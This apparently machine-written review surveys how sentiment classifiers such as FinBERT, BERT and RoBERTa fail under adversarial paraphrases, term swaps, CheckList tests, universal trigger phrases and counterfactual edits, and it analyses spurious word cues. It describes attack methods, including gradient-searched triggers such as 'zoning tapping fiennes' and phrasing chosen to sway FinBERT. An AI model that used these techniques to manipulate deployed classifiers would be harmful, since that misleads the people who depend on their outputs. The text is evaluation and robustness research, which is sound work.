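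FinBERT was fine-tuned on Financial PhraseBank, so the 26 points it lost there were on paraphrases of sentences it had largely learned to classify. Its labels changed more often on the other two datasets. This attack tests at most three paraphrases per text, while TextFooler makes far more queries. FinBERT's drop on PhraseBank is much smaller than BERT's on film reviews under TextFooler, but because the attacks differ, this doesn't show that FinBERT is more robust.

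tommijohnsen concludes that high benchmark accuracy mainly reflects consistency with one way of phrasing things. Similarly, klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, warns that such models are extremely sensitive to a journalist's choice of words. Both go further than the experiment allows. The attack selects the paraphrases that look least familiar to the target, and a journalist who rewords a sentence for other reasons would probably cause fewer errors. A fairer estimate would come from paraphrases picked at random from the 25.

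It is also uncertain whether all the paraphrases keep the original sentiment, because GPT-4o both writes and approves them. Its mistakes can therefore be counted as FinBERT's. The reported examples do look like FinBERT errors, however. FinBERT switches from positive to negative when "fell" replaces "narrowed" in a statement that a company "narrowed its net loss", although both versions mean that the loss shrank. It also labels a neutral sales forecast negative when the figure is expected "to fall between" two amounts.

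According to the review, the models also fail when a paraphrase removes direction words such as "rose" and leaves only the numbers. The review's opening example doesn't fit this explanation, because a model fails to classify a paraphrase as positive even though it says profit "increased" and was "up" from the earlier figure. The paraphrase does omit "10 percent", which may matter more.

Older methods that count words from a sentiment dictionary were even easier to fool. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), GPT-3 rewrites fooled them on close to 99% of negative PhraseBank sentences.

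Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used the same attack to study which sentences are easiest to flip. They calculate a score for each sentence:

Z = distance from the decision boundary ÷ furthest push towards the boundary per unit of paraphrasing

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure the amount of paraphrasing by how far a second language model's vector for the sentence moves. A sentence is vulnerable, and scores low, when FinBERT was nearly undecided about it or when small changes in wording move FinBERT's vector a long way towards another label. On 185 PhraseBank sentences, low scores identified those that a moderate paraphrase could flip, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they used the same paraphrases to estimate the movement of FinBERT's vector and to test the score, so the score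 may do worse on new paraphrases.

An attacker also has to get the altered text to the classifier. klementoninvesting points out that hedge funds usually take their text from official news feeds or real tweets, so an outsider would have to break into the feed. tommijohnsen notes that a company that writes its own announcements doesn't face this obstacle. It could choose the phrasing that FinBERT scores most favourably without stating anything false.

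### Reversals that FinBERT misses

A classifier should also change its label when the meaning changes. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested this by swapping financial terms for rough opposites, such as "profit" for "loss" and "revenue" for "cost". They started with 657 sentences from the same three datasets and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select 317 that named a company and gave a performance figure. Gemini then made the swaps, leaving all names and numbers unchanged.

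FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of the 317 edited sentences (90.85%). It still labeled a sentence negative when a 16% drop in "earnings" became a 16% drop in "losses", and it still labeled another positive when "operating profit rose" became "operating cost rose". Its label did change when growth in operating profit became growth in operating loss.

FinBERT kept its label for 191 of the 213 sentences it had classified as positive and 94 of the 100 it had classified as negative. The paper says the attack worked best on positive sentences, but these figures point slightly the other way, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

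Cioboata and Bildea don't report having people check the altered sentences. Some may contain other news that justifies the old label, and a few swaps may have produced nonsense. But even if the original label was still correct for a third of the altered sentences, and FinBERT was right about all of those, it would still have been wrong about 182 of the remaining 211, or 86%.

The cause is less certain. Cioboata and Bildea argue that FinBERT's attention concentrates on verbs and numbers and gives little weight to the noun, but they did not measure attention on the swapped words. They also argue that shifting the positions of words makes no difference, because swaps succeeded about as often whether or not they changed the number of tokens. However, their percentages imply that only 12 of the 317 swaps changed that number.

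This study counts an attack as successful when the model keeps the same label despite a real change in sentiment, whereas the paraphrase study counted one as successful when harmless rewording changed the label. A classifier that labels every sentence positive would look perfectly robust to rewording but miss every reversal of sentiment.

FinBERT both misses reversals in meaning and changes its label when a paraphrase keeps the meaning. It changed its label for only 9% of the sentences in which Gemini had reversed terms, but for 30% to 54% of those GPT-4o had paraphrased. The comparison is rough because the attack chose paraphrases to cause a label change, while Gemini did not choose its swaps that way. Both errors could occur if FinBERT associates "fell" with negative sentiment regardless of what fell. It would then miss the difference between falling earnings and falling losses, and would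 switch to negative when a loss that "narrowed" is reworded as a loss that "fell". Counterfactual datasets test for missed reversals in a similar way, but with texts rewritten by people.

### CheckList and the commercial services

Commercial services also made both kinds of error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. They ran the tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on SST-2, which had clean accuracy of 92.7% and 94.8%, respectively.

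CheckList has three types of test. The first uses simple sentences with an obvious answer, which a program generates by filling templates with words from a list. The second changes a detail in a real text that shouldn't affect the sentiment, such as the name of a city, and checks that the prediction stays the same. The third makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the score more positive.

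The table gives failure rates for five tests of the first type, with one example of each.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
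| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

All five systems usually recognised a plain opinion. The commercial services almost always failed when the negation came at the end of the sentence or far from the word it negated. These failure rates don't estimate how often the services misclassify text from real customers. The sentences in each test have much the same structure, so a 100% failure rate can reflect one weakness repeated across hundreds of sentences.

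RoBERTa did much better than BERT on negation. On the "but it wasn't" sentences, its failure rate was almost 78 points lower, although its clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 2.1 points higher. The two models were within a point or two under TextFooler in the larger attack experiments, so neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under a synonym attack would have revealed the difference on negation. However, Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one model of each type, and another fine-tuning run might give different results.

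BERT and RoBERTa did far worse than the commercial services on neutral statements. BERT failed 98.4% of tests such as "This aircraft is not private", compared with about 40% for Microsoft and Google. SST-2 has no neutral label, so the team counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. The failure rate is high mostly because training never rewarded predictions in that range.

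Harmless changes caused fewer failures. Switching place names changed the prediction for 20.8% of texts with Google's service, 14.8% with Amazon's and about 7% with each of the other three systems. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of predictions across the five systems. These tests, like the random edits that Neerudu and colleagues tried, did not search for the most damaging change.

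The 2019 results describe the services as they were then, since a provider can replace the model behind a service at any time. A later test in the same style, *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), examined a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa-large. In an analysis of the sentences where the classifier failed, accuracy varied with the adjective, from 70% for "appealing" to 29% for "outstanding". Because the analysis concentrates on failures, these figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary reviews, but they suggest that even a large RoBERTa model can misclassify sentences containing strong, common words of praise.

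## Word cues in the training data and inside the models

In several errors from the audits, the classifier appears to have tied a label to a single word. FinBERT seemed to treat "fell" as bad news whatever had fallen, and BERT often missed a negation at the end of a sentence. A lexical cue is a word or short phrase whose presence shifts a model's prediction. Every sentiment classifier needs such cues because reviewers express opinions in words. Errors arise when a classifier relies on a cue that the rest of the text overrides or that doesn't express an opinion.

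### Sentiment words, reversed sentiment words and spurious cues

In "a dreadful film", the word "dreadful" expresses the reviewer's opinion, and a classifier should use it. In "not dreadful", "not" reverses its meaning, so a classifier that still predicts "negative" relies too heavily on a real sentiment word. A sentiment word can also describe something other than the film. *CausalSent* (2025) gives an IMDB example in which a character is "happily surprised by the girl he loves", while the reviewer calls him an awful actor.

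A word cue is spurious only if it correlates with the label without expressing an opinion, as a director's name or a genre might. If most training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, for example, a classifier may learn to treat his name as praise.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue with another word that fits the context would change a text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text with the opposite label would flip that label. "Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity, since removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but low on sufficiency, since it can reverse either praise or criticism. Joshi and colleagues call a word spurious to the extent that it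 is insufficient, so their definition covers "not" and, to a small degree, even "dreadful". "Spielberg" belongs to their narrower category of "irrelevant features".

The distinction affects how to test a classifier. To check for a spurious cue, a tester can replace "Spielberg" with another director's name and see whether the prediction stays the same. That check doesn't work for "dreadful", because the prediction should change when the word does. The tester has to keep "dreadful" and change its context, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether RoBERTa-large wrongly assumes that the second sentence follows whenever most of its words appear in the first. On pairs where the second sentence did not follow, the model was right 93.6% of the time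 with ordinary examples and 56.2% with a set built around harder grammar. A sentiment classifier's low score on reversed sentences can likewise reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on one word.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position on word cues. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. Their example is "amazing". It can appear in sarcasm, in a metaphor or after a negation, and a competent reader works out its role from the context. If the word alone predicts the label in a dataset, a model can score well without learning how words combine. For two labels, their condition is

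P(positive | the text contains the word) = 0.5 for every word

Real datasets don't meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as selective rejection. Suppose that a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the person collecting the data throws away a share r of the negative ones that contain it. The share of positive texts among those that remain is then

1 / (2 − r)

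If the collector rejects a third of the negative texts, the positive share is 60%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't change it. Nobody literally builds datasets like this, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of how human habits affect a dataset.

To find words that depart from an even split, they use a standard test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

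Here n is the number of texts with the word, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. If a word occurs in 400 reviews and 240 of them are positive, p̂ is 0.6. With p₀ at 0.5, the denominator is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025 and z = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4, so the observed share is four standard errors above an even split.

A z-score of 4 would be strong evidence for one word chosen in advance, but among 28,000 words, about one would reach that score by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of that size and corrected for the number of words, which raises the threshold to nearly 5. If 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive, the word would have to occur in more than 600 reviews to pass.

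A very common word can pass the test with only a tiny imbalance between positive and negative reviews. A word that appears in 12,500 of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would reach z = 5.6 if 52.5% of the reviews containing it were positive. A high z is therefore evidence that a word and a label go together, but it doesn't measure how strongly. The test also assumes that the texts are independent, which is unrealistic for the larger version of SST-2 because one sentence can supply many overlapping phrases.

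Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn such word cues, but in natural language inference rather than sentiment analysis. They gave classifiers single words as input and compared the outputs for the 50 words with the highest z for each label with those for the 50 lowest. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that shares weights across layers, the average probability of the matching label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For a RoBERTa model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect inside a full sentence could be larger or smaller.

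### Why a correlation need not be a fault

One objection is that "amazing" predicts praise because it means something good. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive labels in some dataset. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" also reverses the sentiment, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged.

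Eisenstein then works out what a dataset would need for every word to be uninformative, using a toy grammar of sentences with a subject, a verb and an adjective. Each topic must be equally common in praise and criticism, and so must negation. Writers must also negate exactly half of their sentences. If they instead negate 10%, and positive and negative sentences are equally common, words of praise such as "delicious" appear in 90% of positive sentences ("was delicious") and 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). A sentence with such a word is then positive 90% of the time. This correlation arises without anyone introducing bias, because people say "delicious" more often than "not disappointing".

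Changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment even in the perfectly balanced dataset, where the adjective alone doesn't predict the label. "Pizza" can predict the label without affecting the sentiment. Counting words and labels therefore can't show which words affect the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that this requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a film's cast list is not an opinion about the film.

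Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words wouldn't achieve its purpose anyway. Their example is a training set with four items:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes the test for single words. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would leave the same problem with triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that a default reading is useful when a text gives little context, and that a reader should then assume "amazing" is praise.

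Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting "amazing" helps a model classify real reviews accurately, and object only to treating this as evidence of understanding. For a working sentiment classifier, a high z is therefore a reason to examine a word, but it doesn't show that using the word is a mistake. The z-test would flag both "dreadful", which expresses sentiment, and "Spielberg", which doesn't, if both were common enough.

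### Shuffling the words

If classifiers mostly add up the sentiment of individual words, the order of the words should hardly matter. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each model on SST-2, picked development sentences that the model classified correctly, half positive and half negative, and shuffled the words at random. Guessing would get half of the shuffled sentences right, and a model that ignores word order would get all of them right.

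| Change to the sentence | Predictions still correct |
|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 84.0% |
| Two-word chunks shuffled | 88.4% |
| Three-word chunks shuffled | 90.6% |
| Two nouns swapped | 97.8% |

The classifiers' confidence also stayed high, averaging 0.99 on the original sentences and 0.96 on the fully shuffled ones. One RoBERTa classifier confidently labeled "'s thrilling film are performances the" positive, as it did the original sentence.

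A person would probably do the same, since nothing in the shuffled sentence suggests a bad review. Swapping two nouns also rarely changes a reviewer's verdict. The results therefore reflect SST-2 as much as the models. In most of its sentences, the words alone reveal the sentiment, so training on them does little to teach a model word order.

Pham and colleagues also tested how well a single word predicts a sentence's label. For each sentence that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the development set, they found the most important word with LIME, a method that hides words at random and measures how the prediction changes. About 57% of these words appeared in a published list of opinion words. When the word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They conclude that one word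 is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the development set.

That figure looks too high. The words on the list cover only about 37% of the development set (0.65 × 0.57), so the rest of the 60% must depend on words whose sentiment nobody looked up. LIME also picks the word that most supported the model's prediction, and the prediction was correct in all of these sentences. In a review containing both "charming" and "dull", LIME will tend to pick whichever one agrees with the label. Someone choosing a word without knowing the prediction would do worse.

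Training a model on word order before fine-tuning can reduce this insensitivity. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, which means it relied more on word order. Clean accuracy averaged 94.2% over five runs, compared with 94.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Greater sensitivity to word order therefore didn't improve accuracy on SST-2, which may be why ordinary training doesn't produce it.

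### Which words a finished classifier uses

Shuffling shows that predictions depend mostly on individual words, but not whether those words express sentiment. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched BERT classifiers in three steps for words that influence predictions without expressing sentiment.

One method for finding spurious word cues first scores each word by the attention it receives in BERT's last layer, which is roughly its weight in the vector passed to the classification head. It averages these scores over a whole dataset, lowers the scores of rare words, and then compares datasets. A word such as "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, so a word that matters in only one of the two is suspect. This test also flags legitimate cues such as "delicious", so the last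 step replaces each suspect word with near-synonyms and takes it off the list if accuracy hardly changes. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Three crowdworkers then judged whether each word on the list determined the sentiment of sample sentences. If it did not, it counted as a true spurious cue. The table gives the share of such cues among the top 50 words after each step.

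| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The first column may be the most informative. Of the 50 words that mattered most to BERT on SST-2, only one was spurious. The others were words like "terrific", "impeccable" and "heartfelt". On kitchen products, 39 of the top 50 were spurious, many of them brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. How much BERT depends on spurious cues therefore varies a great deal with the dataset, and it seems to depend on them relatively little for film sentences.

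Even after all three steps, two thirds of the words flagged for SST-2 were false alarms. The confirmed cues include "sitcom", "longest" and "recycled", though a reviewer who calls a plot recycled is arguably expressing an opinion. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attention does not reliably show what a model uses, although integrated gradients, another attribution method, gave almost the same share of true cues on SST-2 (34%).

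Hiding the confirmed cues during training made little difference to accuracy on other kinds of reviews. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7% for a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on kitchen products, and from 71.5% to 72.8% for one trained on kitchen products and tested on SST-2. These small gains suggest that spurious words were not a major source of error on new kinds of reviews.

Single examples can mislead about which words a classifier relies on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" and ends with disappointment. They attribute the classifier's positive label to the director's name, but the word "great" in the same sentence could also explain it. *CoBA* (2025) has a clearer example. In an IMDB review of a Nancy Drew film, integrated gradients ranked "Nancy" as the most important word for BERT, even though the review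 also contains "enjoyed" and "entertaining". For RoBERTa, the top word was "succeeded", so two models with similar training can depend on different words in the same text.

### Phrases that flip almost any review

A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a classifier's prediction when placed in front of almost any text. An attacker needs to find a trigger only once, whereas TextFooler has to search for new substitutions in every review. Because a trigger works across so many texts, it also exposes a general pattern in the classifier's behavior.

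Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, use the model's gradients to find triggers. The search starts by placing a filler such as "the the the" in front of each positive review in a batch. The gradients show which replacement words should most raise the probability of "negative" across the batch. The search tests the best candidates, keeps the most damaging combinations and repeats. It excludes words on a list of sentiment words to rule out trivial triggers such as "amazing".

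On SST, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. None of these words expresses an opinion (Fiennes is an actor's surname and comedy is a genre), so they come close to being purely spurious cues.

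The target was an LSTM, though, not BERT or RoBERTa. *MINIMAL* (2021) attacked the same models with triggers built without any reviews, and reduced accuracy about as much. Its triggers also reduced accuracy by more than 50% on a second LSTM with different word vectors. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) looked for phrases that read more like English. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced accuracy on positive SST reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. That phrase contains no listed sentiment word, but "accident" and "empty" have negative connotations, and a list can't include every such word.

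In May 2026, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues reported even larger drops in accuracy on SST in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They limited the search to common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and used the language model GPT-2 to remove unnatural phrases. Their best triggers cut accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

The search for triggers didn't exclude sentiment words. The trigger for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the one for negative reviews is "fearlessly captivating vulnerability". A person who read the first phrase followed by praise would at least hesitate, so some of the flipped predictions may not be errors. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews reduced accuracy to 38%. With these triggers, the classifier gives three strong words more weight than a whole sentence of contrary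 opinion. This shows that it relies too much on real sentiment words, but it isn't evidence of spurious cues.

Some of the reviews on which the trigger failed begin with criticism and then turn to praise, such as one that calls a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier has learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still", which would mean it does more than add up words. The paper doesn't name the classifier. Since it builds on the code from 2019, the target may well be another LSTM, and the result can't show that BERT has the same weakness in 2026.

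### Before and after fine-tuning

The shuffling, attribution and trigger experiments all examined classifiers that had already been fine-tuned. They show that the classifiers rely on single words, but not that fine-tuning caused this, since a model might already associate some names or genres with praise after pretraining. Two studies looked inside the same model before and after fine-tuning.

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared BERT, ALBERT and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) with copies fine-tuned on SST-2. They ran the SST-2 training sentences through each version and recorded the vector of every word at every layer. They then clustered each layer's vectors into 600 groups. They called a group positive if at least 95% of the words in it came from positive sentences, negative if at least 95%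 came from negative ones, and neutral otherwise.

In the pretrained models, every word group at every layer was neutral in sentiment. Fine-tuning produced positive and negative groups in the last layers of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and from the third layer onwards in ALBERT. Groups based on grammar, such as past-tense verbs, mostly disappeared from the last layers.

It is less clear that the arrangement shows the model relies on single words. Even "the" could end up in a positive group if its vector reflects the sentiment of the surrounding sentence, so a model that captured the meaning of every sentence perfectly might show the same pattern.

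Durrani and colleagues therefore took words from the most polarised groups and put them, one at a time, in front of sentences that the model had given the opposite label. The table shows how often a single word flipped the prediction. The ranges cover groups from the last three layers.

| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41–44% | 41–45% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 42–43% | 30–34% |
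| ALBERT | 69–77% | 70–74% |

This is the closest thing to a trigger experiment on BERT itself, and it suggests that one well-chosen word often affects the prediction more than the rest of the input does. However, the chosen words could include real sentiment words, and there is no comparison with randomly chosen words. The flips are also evidence only about the fine-tuned models.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of cause, because the researchers planted the spurious cue themselves. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews and, as a control, on an unfiltered random sample of the same size.

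They then fed each version of the model one word at a time and looked for the words with the most similar vectors. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". After training on the filtered reviews, they included "flawed", "baffled" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "library" and "store" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

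To measure the change, Chew and colleagues give a reference classifier a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before fine-tuning and the 100 from after. The score is the average change in the predicted probability of positive sentiment:

score = average of |f(neighbour before) − f(neighbour after)|

A high score means that the word has moved from neutral company into a crowd of sentiment words, or the reverse.

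| | Trained on filtered reviews | Trained on random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "movie" | 67.4 | 0.09 |
| Score for "film" (not filtered) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on reviews filtered the same way | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews with a planted word | 53.3% | 95.6% |

Both classifiers started from the same pretrained RoBERTa and were trained the same way, so the filtered reviews must account for the difference. The classifier trained on them performed very well on similar reviews but little better than guessing on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning can therefore create a reliance on a spurious cue that the pretrained model didn't have. The control shows that fine-tuning doesn't create this reliance on "movie" when the word doesn't predict sentiment in the training data.

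The damage was partly in RoBERTa's own layers. When Chew and colleagues froze those layers and trained only a head on the filtered reviews, accuracy was 89.5% on filtered reviews and 77.3% on ordinary reviews with a planted word. The head alone therefore learned some of the false link, but the gap was 12 points, compared with 42 when the whole model was fine-tuned. Giving the fully fine-tuned model a new head trained on unfiltered reviews raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 88.9%, still about 7 points below the control.

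When "book" and "movie" each went with one label 80% or 90% of the time instead of always, they still drifted towards positive and negative words respectively, but less. The study's natural example is "Spielberg" in SST-2, where 92% of the texts containing the name are positive. Before fine-tuning, its neighbours were mostly similar-looking names such as "Spiegel" and "Goldberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite", "important" and "remarkable". This case has no unfiltered control, but the change has the same form as the one seen with the planted words.

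Chew and colleagues also used the score to search SST-2 for other spurious cues, and human annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50. The confirmed words include "not", "problem" and "bottom". "Not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes. Some of the confirmed words are therefore ones that the classifier needs but uses too simply, and the share of irrelevant words is probably lower than 53%.

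## Tests with counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes a text as little as possible while reversing its true label. A classifier that relies too much on individual words such as "not" and "great" should do badly on edited reviews, because most of the words stay the same. The typical error is to keep the old label, whereas a synonym attack tries to make the classifier change its label when the true label hasn't changed.

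### Reviews rewritten by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had Mechanical Turk workers rewrite 2,440 IMDB reviews so that the opposite sentiment label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, and they spent about five minutes on each one. Two workers rewrote each review. The team rejected the roughly 2% of rewrites that were spam or had the same sentiment as the original, then kept one version of each review at random.

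One reviewer calls the film *Election* "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" and praises its "deep and realistic view". A worker revising the review changed the first phrase to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing". The worker kept the words "deep" and "realistic" but put them in scare quotes and added "(who are they kidding?)". A classifier that adds up words would still count both words as praise. Other workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or wrote that a film's setting was "supposed to be" fantastic.

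There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. When two editors revised the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either editor were changed by both.

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model and tested them on the original and revised versions of 488 reviews. The SVM and naive Bayes models use only weighted word counts. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and ELMo is an older set of pretrained word vectors, used here with an LSTM. Each cell gives accuracy on the original reviews, then on the revised ones.

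| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on about 3,400 originals | Trained on 1,707 originals and their revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% → 51.0% | 85.1% → 54.3% | 83.7% → 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% → 47.3% | 82.4% → 48.2% | 86.1% → 91.2% |
| BiLSTM | 79.3% → 55.7% | 80.4% → 59.6% | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| ELMo with LSTM | 81.9% → 66.7% | 82.4% → 61.1% | 85.0% → 92.0% |
| BERT-base | 87.4% → 82.2% | 90.2% → 86.1% | 88.5% → 95.1% |

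The word-counting models trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. Most words in a revised review come from the original, and these models still count them towards the old label. Naive Bayes fell to 42.8% when trained on 19,000 original reviews, which is worse than guessing.

BERT lost only 5.2 points on the revised reviews, a little over two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Training on more data, 19,000 original reviews, barely narrowed the gap, to 4.9 points (93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on revised ones). Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT held up better because it was pretrained on so much other text, where the spurious patterns in IMDB may not hold.

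These drops reflect more than reliance on word cues, because the revised reviews also differ in style from the originals. A BERT model trained to tell revised reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time. Models trained only on revised reviews also did badly on originals. The BiLSTM, for example, scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. In the last column of the table, every model does better on revised reviews than on originals, so revised reviews are not harder once a model has trained on similar ones.

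Kaushik and colleagues also looked for sentiment information in the words that editors left unchanged. They deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, trained classifiers on what remained and tested them on intact reviews. The BiLSTM scored 60.2% and the SVM 57.8%, so the remaining words correlate somewhat with the labels. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

The linear models had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" and "script" with negative ones. These associations disappeared when the models were trained on both the original and edited versions of each review, because editors rarely changed such words and each one therefore appeared about equally often with both labels.

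### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers rather than crowdworkers edit the same 488 test reviews. A contrast set consists of a test item and one or more similar items, usually with a different label. The editors worked without seeing a model's predictions, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

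In one short review, the reviewer has high hopes for a film despite a bad notice in the paper, sits through it feeling "extremely tolerant" and feels "quite sick by the end". The edited version changes only two words, making the reviewer "extremely amused" and "quite happy". The "bad" notice appears in both versions.

BERT's accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample of at least 100 pairs, so the edits hadn't made the sentiment harder for them to recognise. BERT's drop was about twice the 4.9 points it lost on the crowdworkers' edits after training on 19,000 reviews. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT set-up as Kaushik and colleagues so that these results could be compared.

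They also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. For BERT it was 77.8%. In about 22% of pairs, BERT got exactly one version right, and it almost never got both wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, nearly all of its errors came from giving both the same label.

*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports higher consistency for RoBERTa (87.1%) than for BERT (82.4%) on IMDB contrast sets. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 93.0%. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried five learning rates and kept whichever did best on the edited test reviews.

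### Does training on the edits help?

Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, adding the revised reviews to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on revised test reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% but lowered its accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points. Since crowdworkers following the same instructions wrote both the training and test edits, some of the gain must come from BERT learning the crowdworkers' style.

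Tests on other kinds of text avoid that problem. With the same number of training texts, BERT trained on both versions scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained only on originals. On Yelp reviews the scores were 89.4% and 85.3%, and on tweets 82.9% and 79.3%. The BiLSTM gained more than BERT, with an increase of almost 17 points on Amazon reviews.

This is good evidence that a model can learn more from an edited review than from another ordinary one, but not that collecting edits is worth the effort. Ordinary IMDB reviews already come with labels, while writing one edited version of each of the 1,707 training reviews took about 140 hours. A developer would need to know how the BERT trained on 19,000 originals did on Amazon, Yelp or Twitter, which Kaushik and colleagues don't report.

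The results are worse for natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited pairs to the training data improved accuracy on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models less accurate on deliberately difficult examples.

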